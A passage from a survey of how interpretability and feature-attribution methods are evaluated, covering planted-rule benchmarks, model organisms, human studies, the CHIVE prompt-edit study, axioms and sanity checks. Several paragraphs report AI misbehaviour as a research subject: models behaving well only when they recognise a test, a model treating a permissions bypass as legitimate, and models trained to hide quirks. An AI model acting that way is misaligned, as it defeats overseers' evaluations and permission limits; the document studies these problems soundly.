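| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE features, ranked by activation and rarity | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens treats a model's intermediate activations as if they came from the last layer and converts them into word predictions. Its scores depended mostly on which field it was scoring. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tools show how a model represents the task, while gradients show what it does with each field. For example, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent for BMWs will activate on any BMW, whether or not the rule mentions the brand.

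This explanation fits the logit lens and the activation-based SAE scores, but none of the three factors explains the scores in the last row. The labels may be part of the reason. Zhong and colleagues scored a field by adding up the latents whose written descriptions mentioned it, and the latents that ranked highest by gradient almost never had such a description. A latent could carry the rule and still add nothing to the field's score if its label described programming. The result therefore shows that labelled SAE features aren't a useful guide for this agent, but it doesn't show whether the problem is in the latents or the labels.

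### Whether training forces the intended reliance

An answer key is useful only if the model works the way its builders intended. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection against earlier benchmarks. Adebayo and colleagues had built a dog-and-bird dataset in which the background matched the label perfectly, and had concluded that a correct attribution should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues retrained a model on this dataset and found that it was highly accurate on the background alone, but also on the animal alone. An attribution that highlighted the animal might therefore have been right.

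They make a similar complaint about a second experiment, in which Yang and Kim added dogs to only some kinds of scene: a classifier could ignore the dogs, because the scene already determines the label. But Yang and Kim had checked this and found that their classifier did use the dogs. When only bamboo forests had dogs in training, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%.

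Random labels close this loophole for inputs, because the artefact is then the only thing to learn from, but they don't determine what happens inside the network. Zhong and colleagues likewise don't claim that their models store the rule as a decision tree. This matters little when testing which fields count, but a test of circuits needs an answer key that lists internal parts. To address this, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench*, a set of small transformers, the type of network used for language models. They trained the models' internal parts to follow a chosen circuit and those outside the circuit not to affect the output.

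### Whether planted rules resemble natural ones

A more serious worry is that a model may store a planted rule differently from one it learns in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a trained model on a narrow set of examples, which may leave unusually clear traces.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting matters. (A model organism is a model trained to show a particular behaviour so that researchers can study it.) They planted three harmless quirks in two small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to uncover the quirks with four tools,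 including steering, the logit lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

How easily the tools found a quirk depended heavily on how it had been trained into the model. In the most realistic of the seven methods, Szablewski and colleagues worked the quirk into the data for one stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. These models were the hardest or close to the hardest to interpret for every quirk, by both the activation oracle and steering scores. The researchers also trained fresh models on the outputs of models with planted quirks. The oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these copies, compared with 41.1% in directly trained models. Reordering the training data made little difference for the one quirk they checked, so chance variation in training probably doesn't explain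 the gaps.

The ranking of the training methods also changed from one quirk, tool and base model to another, which is a problem for any benchmark that plants its rules in only one way. Szablewski and colleagues did not test gradients or relevance patching, so their results don't show whether those methods would still lead if the rules were planted differently. Zhong and colleagues varied the text format and mixed general text into the training data, and the methods kept their lead in both cases, but all the models learned their rules through the same kind of fine-tuning.

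### Tuning a method to the benchmark

Once a benchmark has an answer key, developers can tune their methods to it. Zhong and colleagues tried this deliberately by having Claude Code, an AI coding agent, spend about 25 hours improving the agent that reads the tools, using only car models without explanations. Claude Code tried 78 versions, and the final one scored 82.7% on those models, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching. The lead shrank to 1.4 points on the other two kinds of decision and to 0.8 points on models with misleading explanations.

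Some of the improvement carried over to the new cases, but these still had ten named fields and a planted decision tree. One successful change added a program that proposed rules based on a single field and searched for the best threshold. This helps with decision trees even if the tool gets no better at extracting information from the model, and it would be of little use if a model's decision depended on the tone of a message. Claude Code discarded more than 45 attempts and found no new source of information in the model's internals, which suggests that the benchmark is not trivial to exploit.

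### Why failing an easy test still counts

Defenders of planted tests accept that success on them proves little about real models, but argue that failure is still informative. Yang and Kim argued in 2019 that a method which fails an easier test will probably fail harder ones too, and Zhong and colleagues call their negative results a lower bound on the difficulty of real audits. The rules Zhong and colleagues planted use a few clearly labelled fields, while a real model may rely on something that has no labelled field.

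The reply works only if the planted case is at least as easy for the method as the natural one. The results of Szablewski and colleagues give this assumption some support, since the more realistic models were often harder to interpret than those with a quirk added afterwards. The reply is also convincing for the watermark tests of Zhou and colleagues. If a method's heatmap spreads weight over a bird that carries no information about the label, it's hard to see why the method would be more accurate on a hospital's X-rays.

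SAEs are a harder case because Zhong and colleagues used ones trained on the original Gemma model, and fine-tuning may have stored the rule along directions for which those SAEs have no latent. The planted rule could therefore be harder for an SAE to capture than a behaviour learned in the original training. Zhong and colleagues tested part of this worry by mixing one part general text with four parts task data, to keep the model closer to its original state. The SAE agent's lead over the agent without tools was 0.5 points before mixing, −0.5 with one kind of general text and 1.7 with another, on 60 models each. These differences are too small to show that mixing helped, and even with mixing the SAEs may still lack a latent for the rule. The failure is therefore good evidence against auditing a fine-tuned model with ready-made SAEs and their labels, but weaker evidence against SAEs trained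 on the model being audited.

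## The case for testing whether explanations help someone predict or fix the model

Zhong and colleagues planted the rules in their models, but they scored each tool mostly by how well an agent could predict the models' decisions using it. Researchers can score explanations the same way for models without planted rules. They give an explanation to a person or an AI agent, set a task that it ought to make easier, and compare the result with that of someone who did the task without it. On this view, an explanation is good if it lets someone do what they otherwise could not, such as predict the model's answer to a new input or repair a fault.

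People want explanations for a purpose, and an influence score doesn't measure whether an explanation serves that purpose. A heatmap might get an excellent deletion score and still leave a radiologist no better at noticing when the classifier is wrong.

Doshi-Velez and Kim set out an early version of this view in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), which classified tests by who takes part and what they do. In an application-grounded test, users do their actual work with the explanation, as when doctors use it to diagnose patients. In a human-grounded test, people do a simplified task, such as guessing the model's output from the explanation. In a functionally grounded test, a computer scores some property that researchers hope is linked to usefulness, and no people take part. Influence scores belong to this last group. They require few resources, but researchers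 still have to show that explanations with better scores are more helpful to people.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count how often researchers test explanations on people. They worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of publications. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. The team read those 253 and found that 128 had tested their method on people, which is 0.7% of the total. (A news story from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, gives the number as 126.)

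The true share is probably higher. The team did not read the other 18,001 papers, and their search terms left out "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which included an evaluation with users. They reply that even a tenfold error would raise their figure only to 7%. The quality of the studies they did find is also a concern. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and many only asked participants whether they found the output explainable, which measures what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

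### Two experiments with people

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether heatmaps help people catch an image classifier's mistakes. The 320 lay participants saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else. Two groups also saw a heatmap, one from GradCAM and the other from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score high. Another group saw the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph in the classifier's internal representation. The last group saw a heatmap from a separate network that outlines the most prominent object in any picture without using the classifier.

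The table shows the percentage of correct decisions. Half of the participants worked with everyday ImageNet categories and half with dog breeds.

| What participants saw besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
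| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

The three heatmaps did not differ significantly on ImageNet. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either Extremal Perturbation or the similar images than with no explanation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that most participants didn't know enough about dogs to use the explanations.

The choice of photographs affects these numbers. The classifier had labelled a third of them correctly and made ordinary mistakes on another third, and the rest contained small alterations designed to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%, more than any group managed on dog breeds. Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted the unaltered ImageNet photographs to match how often each type occurs in practice. A rule that rejected the classifier's labels below a confidence threshold then scored 80.8% on its own, people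 who saw only the confidence scored 84.8%, and people with heatmaps scored up to 88.8%. But the heatmap that ignored the classifier was among those that helped, so at least part of the benefit can't have come from information about how the classifier works.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared automatic scores for individual heatmaps with the accuracy of the people who used them. The correlation was never above 0.22. All three scores measured how well a heatmap matched a box that a person had drawn around the object, a test that Sundararajan and colleagues had already rejected for other reasons. The comparison did not include deletion or any other influence score, so a good influence score might still predict usefulness.

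They repeated the experiment with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw similar images were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps. This agrees with the ImageNet result for lay participants, but with so few people the gap could easily be due to chance.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, borrowed the idea of a placebo from medicine. They asked 796 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to compare pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices. Participants saw a bar chart of feature importances for each model and had to choose which model would be more accurate in the real world. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. All the test listings were in New York, so the New York model was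 the right answer.

Some participants saw SHAP values. Others saw the coefficients of a linear model fitted with ridge or lasso regression. The placebo group saw random numbers in the same kind of chart. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Explanation | Dense data (19 numeric features) | Sparse data (eight more features) |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge coefficients | 55.1 | 46.7 |
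| Lasso coefficients | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

People who saw the random numbers, which contained no information, were still right 60.2% of the time on the sparse data. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants picked the model with the smaller displayed error, although the instructions told them not to rely on it. That strategy would be right for five of the ten dense examples and six of the ten sparse ones, which matches the placebo group's results almost exactly.

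Without the placebo, a researcher would probably have compared SHAP's 69.5% with the 50% expected from guessing and reported a gain of 19.5 points. The gain over the placebo is 9.3 points on the sparse data and 3.1 on the dense data. Ridge regression is a linear model, so its coefficients describe exactly what it computes, but people who saw them on the sparse data did 13.5 points worse than people who saw random numbers.

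### CHIVE: predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Replacing the participants with AI agents makes much larger tests practical. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Would This Change Your Answer?* to study behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. It finds odd behaviour in a language model, then edits the prompt to find out what causes it.

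In one case, a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain a script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9.

CHIVE found this mistake and its cause in four steps:

1. The target model, here Gemma, writes 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
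2. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays fixed from then on.
3. Opus edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways to test possible causes. The target writes 30 new responses to each edited prompt, and a third model answers the fixed question for every response.
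4. A judge model rates how well the experiments support Opus's explanation, and the researchers keep only cases with high ratings.

The parameter names evidently led Gemma to make the mistake. It appeared in 26 of 30 responses to the original prompt, but in only 1 of 30 when Opus renamed the parameters "a" and "b". With the names "upper" and "lower", it appeared in about 57% of responses. It appeared in 93% when Opus removed the rest of the script, and in 73% when Opus added a comment explaining what the parameters actually did.

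Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured rates as ground truth, because many of Opus's written explanations probably leave out a cause or get one wrong. They turn the rates into claims such as "renaming the parameters would change how often this mistake occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They count a claim as true if the edit moved the rate by 50 points or more, count it as false if the edit moved it by 15 or less, and leave out everything in between. The false claims are hard to dismiss at a glance, because each comes from an edit that Opus had thought worth trying. They also remove claims about vague causes, effects that did not reproduce and edits that changed several things at once, which leaves 1,294 claims about Gemma.

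The answer key therefore consists of influence measurements on the prompt, which the agent has to predict without making the edit. It reads the conversation and one claim, then gives the probability that the claim is true. Some agents can also call a tool up to five times to read Gemma's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes in words what the activation at a chosen token represents. A sparse autoencoder lists the active latents and their labels.

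The table gives each agent's AUROC, the chance that the agent assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. An agent that guesses at random would be expected to score 0.5.

| What the agent could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
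| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two of them made Gemini's much worse. The researchers varied the number of tool calls and the number of tokens per call for Opus. The difference from the agent without tools stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. They had another model spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, but this produced no gain. The result was the same for a second target model, a version of that model that reasons before it answers, and the full unfiltered set of 4,433 Gemma claims. These tests suggest that a large average benefit from the three tools on this task is unlikely.

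### Why the tools did not help

The tools did affect the agents' answers. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user had not named a streamer. Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The agents had to estimate the probability that changing this default would matter, which it did. An agent that read only the conversation noticed where the name came from and gave a probability of 0.56. With the natural-language autoencoder, the agent read descriptions of famous streamers, concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity, and lowered its probability to 0.32.

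The descriptions may well have been accurate, since xqc is a famous streamer and Gemma may represent him as one, but they didn't tell the agent why Gemma wrote the name. Karvonen and colleagues think this problem is general. The tools' outputs almost always mention both the part of the prompt that the edit changes and the behaviour, but the agent can already see both in the conversation. A judge model looked in the autoencoder's output for statements that one caused the other and found them for only 3 of 479 true claims.

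The tools also made Opus predict more often that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

The same kinds of tool had helped agents in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a model to hide a quirk, such as a secret word. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that those tests were easier because training had left an out-of-place concept in the activations, so an agent could look for one that appeared nowhere in the prompt. The cause of natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out.

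Some researchers defend such tools as a source of hypotheses that people can test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. In every case, the models' first three guesses included the published cause in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases is a small sample, and the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Still, this kind of comparison is necessary to support a claim that a tool found something new.

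### What the result leaves open

The agents could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out steering and activation patching because an agent could use them to approximate the experiment it was supposed to predict. They also did not test gradient-based attributions, so their result applies to tools that describe activations, not to attribution in general. They don't know the highest possible score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without making the edit.

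A larger worry is that nobody needs a tool for these questions, because anyone who can run the model can edit the prompt and see what happens. In a comment on the forum version of the paper, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of its authors (apparently Samuel Marks) says that he has more hope for tools where such experiments are impractical. For example, a model might refrain from seriously harming someone only because it recognises that it is being tested. To check this by experiment, researchers would have to build a scenario that offers a chance to do serious harm and still looks real, which is very hard. He had still thought that the tools might help on CHIVE's questions, and he lowered his opinion of them when they didn't.

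Anthropic uses similar tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. In some of them it writes, for example, that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Karvonen and colleagues point out in a blog post that readers find this reassuring only if they assume the model would otherwise not have bypassed the permissions. When such causal claims rest on tools that read activations, they recommend treating the claims as suggestive evidence and stating separately what a reader could have learned from the conversation alone. Their caution seems justified, because the tools failed on simpler questions whose answers people could check.

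### Interpretability as engineering

An explanation can have uses other than predicting a model's behaviour. Stephen Casper argued in a 2023 series of posts that researchers should judge interpretability tools as an engineer would, by whether they help people find and fix faults better than the alternatives.

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has moved in the same direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to "proxy tasks", which are measurable tasks on current models where success should make a researcher more confident of reaching a larger goal. One example is predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour, which is close to what CHIVE's agents have to do. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its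 written reasoning.

The team's main evidence is its own experience with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with a given number of active latents. The scores improved, but the researchers could not say what a somewhat smaller error would let anyone do. They learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE latents would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. SAEs did prove useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but the team decided that this was not enough to justify so much of the field's effort. It doubts that it could have reached that conclusion confidently from reconstruction scores.

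The DeepMind team's favourite success comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction linked to this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The DeepMind team acknowledges that such interventions can change behaviour through side effects. Some of the 8% could be damage from the steering rather than behaviour that the model had been suppressing.

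*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a 2026 position paper by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, turns the engineering view into a standard for the field. It calls work actionable if the findings lead people to make decisions outside interpretability research that they would not otherwise have made. It grades work by how precisely it specifies the action and how well that action has been tested. A method that edits a stored fact in a model, with tests showing that the edit works, does well on both criteria, while a paper that says only that it "could inform safety research" does badly.

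In their checklist, Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to beat standard alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, and to show that a fix doesn't damage the model's other abilities. Many methods would fail the first requirement. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark called AxBench, on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. Bhalla and colleagues had found much the same with simple topics. Orgad and colleagues don't think every project has to meet the standard, and they regard exploratory work as essential.

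They also argue that a successful application is evidence that a finding reflects the model's real behaviour rather than an artefact of the analysis. A fix that works on new inputs rules out some artefacts, but it doesn't prove that the finding describes the mechanism the model normally uses, as Shone and Dunlap's steering results illustrate.

### What else a usefulness test measures

Usefulness depends on the reader, the display and the task as well as on the explanation. In the toy spam filter, a false belief can lead to better predictions than a correct explanation. Suppose someone has to predict what happens to the score when a spammer deletes one item from the message with both words and the link. If they falsely believe that the filter ignores both words, they will correctly predict that deleting either word changes nothing and that deleting the link lowers the score. If they have the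 correct Shapley values, (2, 2, 2), and expect each deletion to lower the score by 2 points, they will be wrong about both words.

The same problem occurred in the experiments. The natural-language autoencoder hardly changed Opus's score, but it lowered Gemini's from 0.793 to 0.654 on the same claims about the same model. Karvonen and colleagues found a clearer dependence on the reader when they trained two models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak AI readers predict what the models would do, but they misled strong readers, which already predicted well from the conversation, because they were confident and often wrong.

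The usual reply is to compare each reader with a similar reader who has no tool. This improves on reporting raw accuracy because it removes whatever the reader could have worked out unaided. Opus's AUROC of 0.812 with an SAE would look impressive if we didn't know that it reached 0.814 by reading the conversation. The comparison also suits the engineering view, because a tool that adds nothing to simpler methods isn't worth using, however accurate its output.

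But a no-tool baseline can't show that a gain came from true information. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, people given a heatmap that ignored the classifier did better than people given no heatmap. In a study with only those two groups, the heatmap would have appeared to explain the classifier. Ruling this out requires a placebo that looks like the real explanation, as in the experiment by Dinu and colleagues. A placebo would also help show why a tool makes performance worse. Gemini may have done badly because the autoencoder's descriptions were misleading, or because any long stretch of extra text would have distracted it.

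When a tool brings no gain over the baseline, the comparison also doesn't show whether the tool's output lacked useful information or the reader failed to use it. Karvonen and colleagues investigated this by having a judge model search the natural-language autoencoder's output for hints that supported each claim. The judge found hints for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. On their own, the hints predicted the answers with an AUROC of 0.60. Adding them to the predictions of an agent that had read only the conversation raised its AUROC by 0.001. The hints were informative, but the agent had already found nearly all of that information in the conversation, so a more skilful reader would probably have gained little from them.

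The accuracy of an explanation matters more when the user can't check the result. An engineer who tests a repair thoroughly can accept it even if the explanation behind it was wrong. But if nobody can build a realistic enough scenario, users can't check a claim that a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. They would have to rely on the tool's record on questions they could check, which justifies trust only if the tool succeeded by giving true information about the model.

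## The case for axioms and control tests

Some researchers evaluate attribution methods without knowing the correct attributions. They list properties that any correct attribution must have and reject methods that lack them, much as a bookkeeper can reject accounts that don't balance without knowing the correct figures. They can check some of these properties by mathematical proof. Others require an experiment, such as scrambling a network's parameters to see whether the explanation changes.

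### Four axioms and the toy model

Researchers call the mathematical properties axioms. Sarpong and Commey argue for them on the ground that a statement such as "integrated gradients satisfies completeness" is a theorem about the method. It holds for every model and dataset that the theorem covers, while a benchmark result may not carry over to the next benchmark. Four axioms come up often:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline.
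- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. A feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.
- **Linearity:** if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

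Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed the two-part form of sensitivity, as *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* sets out. They also required implementation invariance, under which two networks with the same output on every input must get the same attributions, even if they differ internally.

For the toy spam filter, s = 4·max(x1, x2) + 2·x3, leave-one-out gave (0, 0, 2) and Shapley gave (2, 2, 2). Shapley has all four properties. Leave-one-out fails completeness, since its values add up to only 2 of the 6 points, but it has the other three. It gives the two words, x1 and x2, equal values, as symmetry requires. Linearity also holds here, since leave-one-out gives (0, 0, 0) for 4·max(x1, x2) alone and (0, 0, 2) for 2·x3 alone, which add up to its values for the whole filter.

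Sensitivity does not rule out leave-one-out's zeros for the words, even though the filter depends on them. The first half of the axiom applies only when a single feature differs from the baseline, and in this message all three do. Leave-one-out can never violate this half, because removing the only feature that differs restores the baseline and gives that feature the whole difference in output.

So these axioms favour Shapley over leave-one-out only if one accepts completeness. Leino and colleagues saw no reason to require completeness of influence measures, and they also cite Philip Straffin's work on voting power. Straffin compared two power indices, only one of which is complete, and proved that the right choice between them depends on how statistically independent the inputs are. Completeness is therefore not always appropriate, even in the field the axiom came from.

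### How uniqueness theorems work

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of dividing a joint payoff satisfies a set of axioms much like these four. The toy filter shows why. When features can only be 0 or 1, max(x1, x2) equals x1 + x2 − x1·x2, so the score is a sum of four parts:

s = 4·x1 + 4·x2 − 4·x1·x2 + 2·x3

The axioms allow only one attribution for each part:

| Part of the score | x1 | x2 | x3 |
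|---|---|---|---|
| 4·x1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4·x2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −4·x1·x2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 2·x3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 2 |

By sensitivity, a feature gets zero for any part that does not contain it. Completeness fixes the total of each row, and symmetry splits the −4 evenly between the words. By linearity, the attribution for the whole score is then the sum of the rows. The argument works for any model of on-off features, because every such model is a sum of products like these. Leave-one-out differs from Shapley only in the third row. Removing either word changes that row's −4 to 0, so each word gets the full −4, which cancels the 4 it gets on its own.

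Leino and colleagues proved that their 2018 influence measure is the only one that satisfies a different set of axioms. Linear agreement requires each input's influence in a linear model to equal its coefficient. Under distributional marginality, an input has the same influence in two models if their slopes with respect to that input are equal everywhere in the distribution of interest. Distribution linearity requires the influence over a mixture of distributions to be the same mixture of the influences over each distribution.

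Suppose the model is x² and the distribution puts half its weight on x = 1 and half on x = 3. At x = 1 the slope is 2, the same as that of the linear model 2x. The linear model has an influence of 2, so by marginality x² does too at that point. At x = 3 the slope is 6, so by the same argument the influence is 6. Distribution linearity then makes the influence over both points their average, 4. Any distribution is a mixture of single points, so the axioms always give the average slope as the influence. Leino and colleagues extended the result to units inside a network by adding two axioms. A unit's influence must not depend on how the user divides the rest of the network, and a unit that always equals some input must have that input's influence.

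The two sets of axioms conflict even for a linear model. For the model 0.3·x, with x at 10 and a baseline of 0, linear agreement requires an attribution of 0.3 and completeness requires 3. A uniqueness theorem determines which measure to use for anyone who accepts its axioms, but it provides no independent reason to accept them.

### Several Shapley values from one theorem

Shapley's theorem is about games in which every group of players has a known payoff. A model, however, needs a value for every feature before it can produce a score, so someone has to decide what the payoff is when some features are absent. Sarpong and Commey list three common choices. They give different results even for a filter that ignores the words, s = 2·x3. Suppose that half of all messages contain both words and a link, and the other half contain none of them. For a message with all three:

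| What replaces an absent feature | Attribution |
|---|---|
| A fixed baseline of 0 | (0, 0, 2) |
| Its value in a randomly chosen message | (0, 0, 1) |
| Its likely value, given the features that are present | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |

In the second row, the link gets 1 because the average message already scores 1. In the third row, if any one item is present, the link is too, so the expected score rises from 1 to 2 once the first item is known. Each item comes first in a third of the orders.

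All three attributions satisfy Shapley's axioms for their own game, including the third, which gives credit to words the filter never uses. The second and third choices agree when features are independent, but features in real data rarely are. Sundararajan and Najmi concluded that the variety of versions makes the uniqueness result "meaningless" as a justification for Shapley attributions in general. They proved a separate uniqueness result for the version with a fixed baseline, though users still have to choose the baseline.

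The four axioms conflict with other properties that people might reasonably want. *Explainable AI needs formalization* objects to methods that give importance to suppressors, which are variables with no statistical relation to the target. For example, if one microphone records a voice plus background noise and another records only the noise, a model can recover the voice by subtracting the second recording from the first. The second recording is unrelated to the voice, but sensitivity requires a non-zero attribution for it whenever changing only that recording changes the output. Shapley values and integrated gradients give it credit. This seems right for an engineer who wants to know what the model depends on, but wrong for a scientist who wants to know which measurements are related to the voice.

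*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) criticises influential papers for implying that each prediction has a single correct explanation. It treats Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets, the smallest sets of features that are enough for the prediction, as equally valid explanations. The toy filter has two minimal sufficient subsets, each containing the link and one of the two words.

A further conflict arises when features are strongly correlated, because equally accurate models can rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can then be faithful, stable and complete all at once, where a complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. If one model relies mainly on income and an equally accurate one relies mainly on a correlated measure of wealth, a faithful ranking of the two features has to differ between the models, so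 it can't be stable.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

People often use a feature's attribution to predict what would happen if that feature changed. A group studying eligibility rules for cancer trials, for instance, took Shapley values near zero to mean that the corresponding rules had no effect on the trial's measured survival benefit. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such predictions can be no better than guessing.

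Suppose someone wants to know how a model's output changes as one feature moves within a small range around its current value. They have two possibilities in mind, such as rising and falling, and have to choose between them using only the attribution. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that they choose correctly, and let sensitivity (a different use of the word from the axiom) be the same for the second. The main theorem states that for any complete and linear method,

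specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Flipping a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 without using the attribution. The theorem applies to SHAP and integrated gradients, which are both complete and linear. "Linear" has a weaker meaning here than in the list of axioms, requiring only that when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone.

The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around its current value and that the baseline puts some weight on values outside the small range, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

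The proof relies on the fact that completeness ties the attribution to the baseline, which can be far from the input. With a single feature, completeness alone fixes the attribution at f(x) − f(x′). Take x = 1 and a baseline of 0:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Effect of raising x slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
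| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | −4 | Output rises |

Each model is linear between these points and continues with the same slope beyond 1. A and B have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways. A and C behave identically near the input, yet their attributions have opposite signs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a model exists for every combination of local behaviour and attribution value.

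They apply the result to two practical tasks. One is recourse, where a rejected loan applicant wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature. The other is finding spurious features, for example by checking whether a classifier's output responds to a watermark on an X-ray.

This is a worst-case result, and the models people train in practice might be easier cases. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and compared the measured response with the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result is less worrying because the experiment tested single pixels, while people usually read a heatmap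 by regions.

Despite the theorem, most methods are correct for linear models, and the gradient is reliable for small enough changes, although complete and linear methods can fail even for those. The recommended alternative to SHAP for these tasks is to run the model repeatedly and measure influence directly. If the output can change no faster than the input, Bilodeau and colleagues' formula implies that five runs give a 92% chance of noticing that a 5% change in one feature can move the output by 1%. For ten features changing together, they estimate roughly 20,000 runs.

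Some later papers misstate the result. Sarpong and Commey, for example, write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both of the theorem's axioms. The theorem limits what a user can infer from these methods' values, which can still correctly account for how the output differs from the baseline.

### Randomising the model

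Control tests replace proofs with experiments. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) observed that a heatmap can't help debug a network if it would look the same for a network that had learned nothing. An edge detector, which outlines objects without using any classifier, produces images much like some popular heatmaps.

In their main test, Adebayo and colleagues took a trained image classifier and replaced its parameters with random ones, layer by layer from output to input. After each step they computed a new heatmap and compared it with the original. They also randomised single layers on their own. In a separate test they shuffled the training labels, trained a network to memorise them and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

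Attributions from the plain gradient and GradCAM changed substantially when the model's layers were randomized, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed because their attributions hardly changed, even when every layer was random. Guided backpropagation also did badly in Yang and Kim's test with pasted objects.

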